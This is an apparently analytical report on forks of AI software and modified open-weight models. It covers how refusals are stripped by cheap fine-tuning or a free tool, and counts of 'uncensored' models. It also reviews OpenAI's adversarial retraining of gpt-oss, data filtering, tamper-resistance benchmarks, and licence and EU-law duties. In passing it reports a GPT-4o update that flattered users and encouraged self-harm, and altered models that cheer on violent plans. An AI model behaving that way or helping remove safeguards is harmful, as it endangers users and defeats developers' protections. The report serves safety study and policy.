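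*Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs*, a November 2025 press account in The Hacker News, traces the root cause to a flaw in Meta's code. Oligo's evidence of copying is strong for SGLang and Max Server, but it doesn't show that vLLM or Nvidia took the code from Meta. ZeroMQ's Python library offers the unsafe way of receiving messages as a convenience, and Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns of the risk, so several teams could easily have made the same mistake independently. Oligo adds that AI coding assistants tend to repeat common examples, safe or not, so the mistake may keep appearing in new projects.

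Oligo's report of thousands of exposed ZeroMQ connections on the public internet should be read with caution, because Oligo sells a product that detects these weaknesses. Also, only some of the connections clearly belonged to programs running AI models, and an exposed connection isn't necessarily vulnerable.

vLLM's repair did not protect SGLang's users, because SGLang had its own copy of the file and its maintainers had to fix it separately. A copied file is also harder to trace than a fork. Lefeuvre and colleagues find related projects by looking for shared commits, and pasting a file into another project doesn't create one. In this case, a developer had left a comment saying where the code came from. Without it, Oligo would have had to compare the two projects' code.

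### Forks that repair or add protection

Forks can also be safer than the projects they came from. Zhu and colleagues picked out 153 cases in which one fork contained a security improvement that the original project or another fork seemed to lack. They checked each case by hand and confirmed that in 83 the improvement was missing and the other project was potentially exposed. They had selected the cases as likely gaps, so this isn't an estimate of how often projects miss such fixes.

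Much of this work stays in the fork. The typical fork's developers submit only about 7 per cent of their commits to the original project, although maintainers accept 90 per cent of the pull requests they get from forks. Many of the remaining commits are customisations that nobody else would want. When Zhu and colleagues submitted 73 fixes themselves, GitHub's abuse-prevention systems restricted their accounts. Those restrictions make sense, because an attacker could send malicious changes to many projects in the same way. Maintainers had merged three of the fixes by the time of publication.

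A fork can also rescue a neglected project. *Bug-Fix Variants* (2022) gives the small example of Clipy, a clipboard tool for Macs. The original had no new release after October 2018, and a developer with a fork fixed a problem that kept it from starting on newer machines. A more serious case in 2025 involved a flaw in a family of libraries for unpacking archive files. An attacker could smuggle extra files into an archive and, in some programs, run code. The most widely used of these libraries, tokio-tar, was itself a fork that its maintainers had effectively abandoned. The company Astral fixed the flaw in another fork that it maintained, astral-tokio-tar.

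That repair did not help tokio-tar users until they switched. According to Zhu and colleagues, many kept depending on tokio-tar because nobody had announced that maintenance had stopped. When a new project replaces an abandoned one, part of the work therefore falls to users, who have to learn that the old project is no longer maintained and decide whether to trust the people behind the new one.

People who want more protection don't always need a fork. In *Safety Checker*, yekta had planned to fork a newer version of a Stable Diffusion derivative to restore the missing checker, but asked the owners first. They invited a contribution, and yekta sent one. Version 0.8.0 of Diffusers also included a variant of Stable Diffusion with extra safeguards. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* page describes it as drastically reducing nudity, violence and images of self-harm, so it covered some of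 what the original checker had ignored. Because the variant was in the official library, people could choose it and still get the library's updates.

Developers can also fork a project to keep its standards strict. By November 2026 several groups had started forks that ban AI-generated code, including Vim Classic, whose developers promise that only humans maintain it. Danny, who is sceptical of these forks but unsure how they will turn out, says they are at a disadvantage because the original project's maintainers can use any of the fork's code, while the fork's developers reject code that an AI tool helped to write. If the original's maintainers use AI to write a security fix, the fork's developers have to write their own version or go without one.

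### Why a shared protocol is hard to fork

A single company can benefit from its own fork of vLLM, but a fork of MCP needs other users, because an AI application and a tool must follow the same rules to work together. Bucknall and colleagues describe the benefit of adopting a protocol as proportional to its number of existing users, so any fork starts at a severe disadvantage.

The severity of the consequences depends on what the fork changes. The shop could require a person to approve every refund and still connect to every existing MCP server, because the servers would receive the same messages as before. A forked software kit could likewise include the "dangerous" mode that OX proposed for starting local servers. Developers who write software for a protocol can already depart from its specification in these ways.

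A change that both clients and servers have to make is much harder for a fork to introduce. If a stricter fork of MCP required every server to check who was connecting, its users would lose access to the roughly two in five live servers that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found had no authentication. Some of those servers ought to be cut off, but a developer who needs one for work has a reason to stay with ordinary MCP, and the server's owner has little reason to add a login for the fork's few users.

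OSI, an early rival to the internet's protocols, faced this problem, although it was a separate design and not a fork. International standards bodies developed it in the 1980s to compete with TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet runs. OSI had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers including IBM. TCP/IP had working software and a fast-growing number of users in universities. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing the OSI standards were discussing them over TCP/IP-based email. The size of TCP/IP's following doesn't fully explain why OSI lost, because OSI was also enormously complex.

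TCP/IP had replaced an older protocol on ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network. On 1 January 1983 the old protocol was switched off for good, and everyone on the network had to use TCP/IP. Nobody could force a similar switch away from MCP, because its servers belong to many different owners, who would each have to decide to move. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's launch, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

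## Whether safeguards survive in modified model weights

The online shop could change its model as well as its code. Suppose it fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b on several thousand old customer conversations to teach it the shop's tone and its rules on returns. The resulting derivative model may handle returns better, but it may also answer some requests that OpenAI trained the original to refuse, even though nobody at the shop wanted that. The shop's engineers would have to test the model to find out.

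### How a derivative model differs from a fork

A trained refusal depends on many of the model's weights at once, and fine-tuning can change billions of them slightly. Unlike a line deleted from a fork's code, a lost refusal therefore doesn't show up when someone compares the original and modified weights.

No maintainer has to approve the change, either, since someone who alters a model usually uploads the result under a new name. Improvements are also harder to pass on. If OpenAI released a version of gpt-oss with stronger refusals, the shop couldn't merge them into its own model the way it would merge a security fix into forked code. It would probably have to fine-tune the new version and test it again.

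Researchers can find related code by looking for shared commits, and they can trace related models in a roughly similar way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical tests of whether two models share any training, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone. These could identify the original behind an unlabelled derivative, but they wouldn't show whether the derivative still refuses the requests the original refused.

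The most important difference between serving a model and publishing it is that a company can't recall a published model. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. People download the other model, gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of the shop's model, from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could take the file down and publish a better one, but couldn't stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

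A developer therefore has to find the weaknesses before release. Casper and colleagues suggest giving access to a small group first and then to more people, while watching for unexpected uses. Stability AI did roughly this, but hurriedly, when it released the first Stable Diffusion to researchers and then to everyone.

### How many models have lost their refusals

People can remove the trained refusals from an open-weight model cheaply, and thousands of the resulting models are available to download. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, puts the number on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Those figures cover one popular technique, and researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, found that models altered with it now outnumber those altered by other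 methods. The 6,000 models are roughly 0.3 per cent of the about two million that the site hosts.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a peer-reviewed article in *Future Internet*, gives the most detailed count, though it is a little older. It covers 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face, found by searching for words that people commonly use to advertise a model without safeguards. The number may be too high because one of the search terms was "roleplay", so it probably includes models that someone altered for interactive fiction with no particular interest in safety. Several pages can also offer the same altered model in different file formats. The number may instead be too low because the search misses models whose owners removed the refusals without mentioning it, and models like the shop's, whose refusals might have weakened by accident.

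The researchers then tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests, covering subjects such as election disinformation and crime. On average these models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. Altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as ones with 70 billion, though a smaller model may still give worse answers. The 20 models make up about 0.2 per cent of the 8,608 pages, so the test shows that removing safeguards can work very well, but not that it worked in every case.

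Removing refusals now takes little skill. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' republication of the investigation. The Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, then got altered models to respond to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The article doesn't say whether specialists checked the responses for accuracy, which would matter much more for a weapon than for abusive fiction.

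The tool's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. Even if both figures are right, far fewer than 13 million people may have downloaded the models. Hugging Face counts downloads for each model page and doesn't publish figures for individual users. A company that rents cloud computers may download the same model every time it starts a new machine, which adds downloads but no new users. The count can also understate the number of users, because someone who downloads a model once can pass copies to any number of people.

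Download counts are even weaker evidence of harm. A person might use an altered model to write a horror story, test a company's defences or plan a fraud, and the developer can't see which because the model runs on that person's own computer. Much of the evidence about use is therefore anecdotal. WXXI News mentions a person in an extremist chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. The evidence is much stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues cite research, including work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, showing that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

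### Refusing to help and not knowing how

A model can fail to help someone build a weapon because it refuses or because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Removing the refusals gives an attacker access to whatever knowledge the model already has. Adding knowledge it lacks takes suitable data, expertise and computing power.

OpenAI examined both problems before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing to retrain one. Using OpenAI's own training software, they first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.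 OpenAI didn't release any of these versions.

The biology results show why the two problems need separate tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the first score would have badly underestimated what the model knew. On a different test, of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the retrained model still scored below the experts, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data for that skill.

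The original model never refused the cybersecurity test questions, so removing refusals did not help, and further training helped very little. In simulated computer networks, neither the original nor the retrained model completed any task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly.

Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its threshold for a serious increase in risk. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. The two performed about equally on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field.

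OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it was deciding whether to release its own product. Still, the test was demanding, and few real attackers would have the same budget, staff and software. A more serious weakness is that the result applies to one model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

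They also gave weight to how much risk gpt-oss added to that from open models already available for download, which they judged to be small. The comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is freely available. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising even if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the absolute level of risk as well.

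Other developers have published much less. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported retraining it as an attacker would before release. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) likewise found little in developers' public statements to suggest thorough testing of what their models can do with the safeguards removed. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through "rigorous internal safety evaluations", and a person close to Meta said the company withholds models that pose a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce that risk. Either company may well run such tests privately, but outsiders can't check the results.

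### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If an attacker can remove a model's refusals but struggles to add knowledge it lacks, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on an ordinary collection of text and others on a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

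The filter worked in two stages. A program first set aside documents that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. A small classifier then flagged the dangerous ones for removal, so that a harmless article about a virus could stay in. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had set aside, which came to 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

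O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats. The questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing it. On the remaining 868 questions, the filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered one, but they scored about the same on unrelated subjects.

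The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text on the filtered subjects, making up to 10,000 updates to the weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after the main training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those added defences, but it didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models. The second result would matter more to a business like the shop, which wants to customise a model without making it dangerous.

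The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, or 34 chip-hours. That is long by the standards of this research, but far smaller than the attack OpenAI simulated. An attacker with millions of dollars and better data might get further. The models were also deliberately modest, and the same filter might not work as well on a much larger model that learns more from each document.

OpenAI had less success when it filtered dangerous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had about as much biology knowledge as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's filtering was less thorough, since a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. This is hard to confirm because, as Casper and colleagues point out, developers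 rarely publish how much they removed.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies to it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of a relevant scientific paper, the models could answer questions about it. A person who can find the right paper could often read it without help, so the model may not add much, but a model with a search tool could find and combine many papers. An extra defence made the models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

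Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly on general tendencies such as toxicity. A model needs specialist knowledge to explain how to grow a virus but hardly any to write an abusive message. Filtering is difficult for computer security because the knowledge that helps someone break into a system also helps its owner protect it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago also objected in The Irish Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material might not recognize when someone is using it for a malicious purpose.

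### The protest over Stable Diffusion 2.0

Users of the first Stable Diffusion could turn off its image checker. For version 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data so that the model itself would be worse at making them. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said on the chat service Discord that the aim was to prevent child abuse imagery: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW means "not safe for work"). A model that has learned both can combine them, so he thought a developer had to leave one out.

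According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, some in the community accused Stability AI of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without such limits, and one of its moderators compared an image model to a paintbrush, which has no restrictions on what it can paint. Mostaque replied that users could add explicit material back by fine-tuning. He also said no critic had given him a good reason to publish a model trained on both explicit images and pictures of children.

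Some of the anger came from users who noticed that version 2.0 no longer imitated certain living artists when asked, and suspected that Stability AI had removed those artists' work. Mostaque said it hadn't. The company had replaced CLIP, the OpenAI model that linked words to pictures, with an alternative whose training data contained fewer artists and celebrities. Users could have looked up such a change in a code project, but with model weights they had to guess from the pictures and then decide whether to believe the developer.

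The Decoder reports the protest but gives no figures for how many people stayed with the older version. Staying was easy, because anyone who had saved version 1 still had a working model trained on explicit images and didn't need to alter version 2.0. Filtering a new release therefore protects people only to the extent that users switch to it. A developer can encourage them to switch by making the new model much better, but people who want what the filter removed have the least reason to do so.

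### Training refusals to last

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. This would be more convenient for developers than filtering, because they could apply it to an already trained model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR. During training, it repeatedly simulates an attacker's attempts to alter the model and adjusts the weights so that such attempts do less damage. The paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers tried.

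Two later studies found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. Partly for this reason, O'Brien and colleagues left it out when they chose defences to compare with filtering.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. For each kind, they made 40 attempts with different settings. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complied.

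An altered model isn't much use to an attacker if it agrees to everything but can no longer think straight. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if the model kept most of its general knowledge. If U₀ is its score on a general test before tampering and U its score afterwards, they required

U ≥ 0.9 × U₀

A model that started at 0.45 had to score at least 0.405 afterwards. Without this rule, the results could be misleading. When the researchers maximised one model's harm score alone, its general score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

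Even with the rule, tampering raised the highest harm score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so larger models don't seem to be safer. The table compares three versions of one Meta model. The second defence, CRL, trains a model to process harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Highest harm score after tampering | General test score before tampering |
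|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.18 |

TAR lowered the harm score, but it left the model with a general score so poor that few developers would accept it. Part of the poor score came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. The rule also compares each model with its own starting point, so a tampered TAR model needed a general score of only about 0.16 to count. The model may have given less harmful answers partly because it was worse overall.

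CRL was almost useless against deliberate attacks, but it helped a little against accidents. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, the average harm score was 0.35 for the undefended model and 0.26 for the CRL version. The shop isn't trying to make its assistant dangerous, so even this modest defence might be worth having, as long as the shop also tests the model after fine-tuning.

Earlier papers reported much better results, mainly because the researchers tested their own defences against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this with a defence called Booster. A carefully tuned version cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, but the score stayed above 0.8 under a full-strength one. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often claim that a model can resist thousands of steps of malicious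 fine-tuning, or the equivalent in training examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences last for only several hundred.

Thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle, because Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might slow an attacker more than the computing, though they consider it unclear how much. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive.

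### Who decides what counts as a safeguard

Some refusals have little to do with preventing harm. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Wallace and colleagues cite it as an "uncensored" model, alongside others whose makers removed refusals more generally. In both cases, someone who disagreed with what the developer had trained a model to avoid downloaded it and changed it without asking.

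If a safeguard is something whose removal makes harm more likely, a refusal to help make a nerve agent clearly is one, and a refusal to discuss a political event isn't. Many other refusals are debatable. For example, refusing to explain how a piece of malware works might stop a criminal, or it might hinder someone trying to remove it from a hospital's computers. Prevalence counts can't distinguish these cases because they rely on labels such as "uncensored", which people use for all of them.

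The developer of the tool that the Financial Times tested objects to leaving such decisions to AI companies. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He compares a model to a search engine and regards criminal use as unavoidable with any tool. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

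His argument is persuasive for political opinions, fiction and other subjects on which reasonable people disagree. It is much weaker for instructions that could help someone kill many people, since hardly anyone thinks companies are narrow-minded for refusing to give those. The alterations affect both kinds of request. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found in its tests that compliance rose consistently for requests that could lead to fraud, psychological manipulation, physical harm and social disorder. Someone who downloads such a model because the original wouldn't write a violent scene also gets a model that is more likely to comply with these requests.

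Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information altered models give than about the encouragement. He told NPR that some of them respond to violent plans enthusiastically, which could push an isolated person further. A company that serves a model from its own machines might notice such a conversation and step in, but nobody can do that when the model runs on a private laptop.

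Hunter also sees legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate possible attacks. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, has warned loudly about altered models, but he told NPR that they can also help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. A model that keeps refusing is little help to defenders who want to know what an attacker could do with one.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes a broader case against restricting open models, based on the effect on countries with little computing infrastructure. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips AI models need. Countries without these chips can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. He argues that if governments restricted open weights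 without offering an alternative, these countries would depend even more on a few foreign companies, and many users would turn to unofficial copies and unsupervised suppliers.

Gomes accepts that the same weights let people remove safeguards, but he points out that closed models aren't immune. Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's customisation service. The problem is more serious with open weights, however, because a company that offers such a service keeps the weights and can inspect what customers submit, suspend accounts or close the service.

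Researchers don't always need a public copy of an altered model. OpenAI had the staff and computers to make its own versions of gpt-oss without refusals, which it studied and kept private. A university group or small security firm might find it much easier to download an altered model that somebody else has published, but anyone who wants to misuse it can download the same file.

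## What licences and laws require of people who modify a project

Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result still has legal obligations. The original developer's licence sets conditions on how the weights are used, and some laws apply to people who modify software or models. Few of these rules require anyone to keep a safeguard, and the ones that do are hard to enforce against a person working on a private computer.

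### Licences that allow people to remove a safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people do almost anything with the material if they keep certain notices. If the online shop published a version of gpt-oss-20b without refusals, it would have to include the licence, keep OpenAI's notices and mark the files it had changed. It wouldn't have to say what it had changed, so people couldn't tell from the mark whether the shop had adjusted the model's tone or removed its refusals. vLLM has the same licence, so the same conditions apply to a fork that drops a safety check.

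A developer who regrets a permissive licence can't easily withdraw it. Robertson explains that changing a licence requires owning the code or getting permission from those who do. The new terms also don't take away rights that people already have in older versions. When Redis Inc. put stricter terms on its database software in 2024, the Linux Foundation launched a fork called Valkey, which continued from version 7.2.4 under the old licence. OpenAI could put stricter terms on its next open model, but the shop could keep using and changing the one it has.

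Projects that want to call themselves open source can't forbid harmful uses in their licences. Under the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains for software, a licence must not restrict anyone from using a program "in a specific field of endeavor". The Initiative mainly wanted to stop licences from shutting out businesses, but the rule also covers weapons research. The rule is useful in practice because a product like the shop's assistant combines software from hundreds of authors. If each author banned the uses they objected to, the shop would need a lawyer to work out what it could still do.

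### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers of open-weight models restrict uses and give up the open-source label. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, one of a family of "responsible AI" licences. The licence lists banned uses, such as exploiting minors, and anyone who shares a derivative must include those bans "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms. It doesn't require anyone to keep the image checker, so a developer could delete it and still comply, provided nobody used the model in a banned way. The licence also calls for users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", but many people preferred version 1 to the filtered version 2.0.

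Meta goes further in its acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3, which forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The Financial Times removed this model's safeguards in less than ten minutes. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models also forbid attempts to get round safety filters.

| Licence | Does it allow people to remove safeguards? | Main duties when sharing a modified model | Who could enforce it |
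|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Yes | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | OpenAI |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (first Stable Diffusion) | Yes, but it bans certain uses | Pass on the bans | The model's licensors |
| Llama 3.3 licence | No, if the removal is intentional | Include the licence, start the new model's name with "Llama" | Meta |
| Gemma terms (2024) | No, if it means getting round safety filters | Pass on the bans, mark changed files | Google |

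A person whose face appears in an abusive image generally can't sue under these licences, because the agreement is between the developer and the user. The developer has to notice the breach, find the person responsible and decide a lawsuit is worth the money.

Developers have rarely, if ever, gone to court to enforce these terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley found that people regularly broke such terms, but no model developer had sought damages or a court order in response. Some had suspended accounts, which doesn't stop anyone from using a model they have already downloaded. Henderson and Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce many of these terms. A licence normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns, and they argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights.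 If they're right, a developer would have to rely mostly on contract law, which is difficult to use against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

The terms also tend to disappear as models are passed along. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, traced family trees among roughly two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences drifted from restrictive to permissive terms, often in violation of the original licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), by James Jewitt and colleagues, followed models into applications on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, the application's developers had dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence.

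Both studies compared declared licences, and a wrong label doesn't cancel the original terms. But someone who downloads a derivative labelled "Apache 2.0" has little reason to suspect that Meta's or Stability AI's bans might still apply. Most of the people who mislabelled derivatives were probably careless, since many uploaders pick a licence from a menu without reading the original.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

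A law can bind people who never agreed to a licence. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and puts most of the duties on a model's provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it under a new name seems to fit that description, but the Act doesn't specify how large a change has to be to make them a provider.

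Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (broadly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

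Developers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A standard estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose a company trained a 70-billion-parameter model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The mark for modifiers is then a third of that, or 10²⁴. If somebody fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text for one business, they use about

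6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuning uses about 1/24,000 of the threshold compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible speed for a high-end chip, one chip would finish the fine-tuning in about 29 hours but would need about 79 years to reach the threshold.

The model's size doesn't affect this comparison, because the parameter count N is the same in the original training and in ordinary fine-tuning. To reach the threshold, the modifier has to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or roughly 2.4 trillion in the example. The European Commission (2025) chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

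A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead, which for most models is a third of 10²³ FLOP. The compute in the example is still about 800 times smaller than that.

People who remove refusals therefore fall far below the compute threshold. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", because the modifications that matter most for safety need very little computing. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but it is a poor way to tell whether the model still refuses harmful requests. In research Gomes cites, weakening the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model cost less than $0.20.

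The wording of the guidelines leaves regulators some room, because the test is whether the change is significant and the one-third mark is only an indication of that. The European Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third, and presents this as a way to spare most developers from regulation. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

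Lowering the threshold would also have a limited effect. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary model mostly has to document the changes, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the modifier is outside the EU, the guidelines also require a representative there. None of these duties requires the modifier to preserve the model's refusals. With a much lower threshold, thousands of people who had only adjusted a model's tone would have to do this paperwork, and a determined person could still publish an unrestricted model after completing it.

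The duties are much heavier if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk. A modifier who passes the mark must then notify the Commission, test the new model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its exemptions for open-source models don't apply above that level. The Commission also won't accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to remove a model from this class. This makes sense especially for open weights, because other people can remove the safeguards.

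That threshold may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, according to the report, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models whose modifiers could face the heavier duties. According to the guidelines, the approach to modifiers may also change as people begin to use more computing for modifications.

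For models below the systemic-risk level, the Act doesn't require providers to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative if the weights are public and the licence allows use, modification and distribution. A developer who banned people from modifying a model's refusals might therefore lose these exemptions.

The Act may not cover hobbyists who publish altered models for no commercial reason, because it regulates models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. It does cover a company that uploads a free model to attract customers, and the guidelines treat that company as the provider, not the website that hosts the file.

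Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Liability for damage could matter more to a business than the one-third mark. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it can be liable as if it had made the product. Whether a change is substantial depends on how it affects the product's safety, so a small edit could count. The Directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it again doesn't cover hobbyists.

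### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of foundations and volunteers

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models barely apply to vLLM's access key or MCP's software kits. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, is more relevant to them. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* notes that the law defines software broadly, as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A serving program clearly fits this definition, but a file of model weights may not on its own, because it is a set of numbers. The law is also about cybersecurity, so it doesn't require a model to refuse anything.

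Manufacturers, the companies that put products on the EU market under their own name, have the heaviest duties. From 11 December 2027 they have to supply products with a secure configuration by default. They also have to check the components they build in, including open-source ones. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainers, and if they write a fix, they must share it. A company that sells a product containing its own copy of vLLM could therefore no longer keep a security fix to itself, which addresses one weakness of forks. A company can also become the manufacturer of someone else's product by substantially modifying it and supplying the result. If a vendor sold a fork of vLLM with the safe-loading check turned off, it would probably be responsible for that default.

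The Act created a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for bodies such as foundations. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The Linux Foundation, whose funds host PyTorch, vLLM and MCP, looks like a clear example. Stewards have to write and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must also cooperate with the authorities, who can't fine them for breaches.

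A steward's duties don't include approving code, so the law doesn't give the Linux Foundation a reason to overrule a maintainer's choice of default. The law could still affect disputes indirectly, because companies that have to ship secure products will want components with safe defaults, and many of these companies sit on the foundations' boards or pay the maintainers' salaries.

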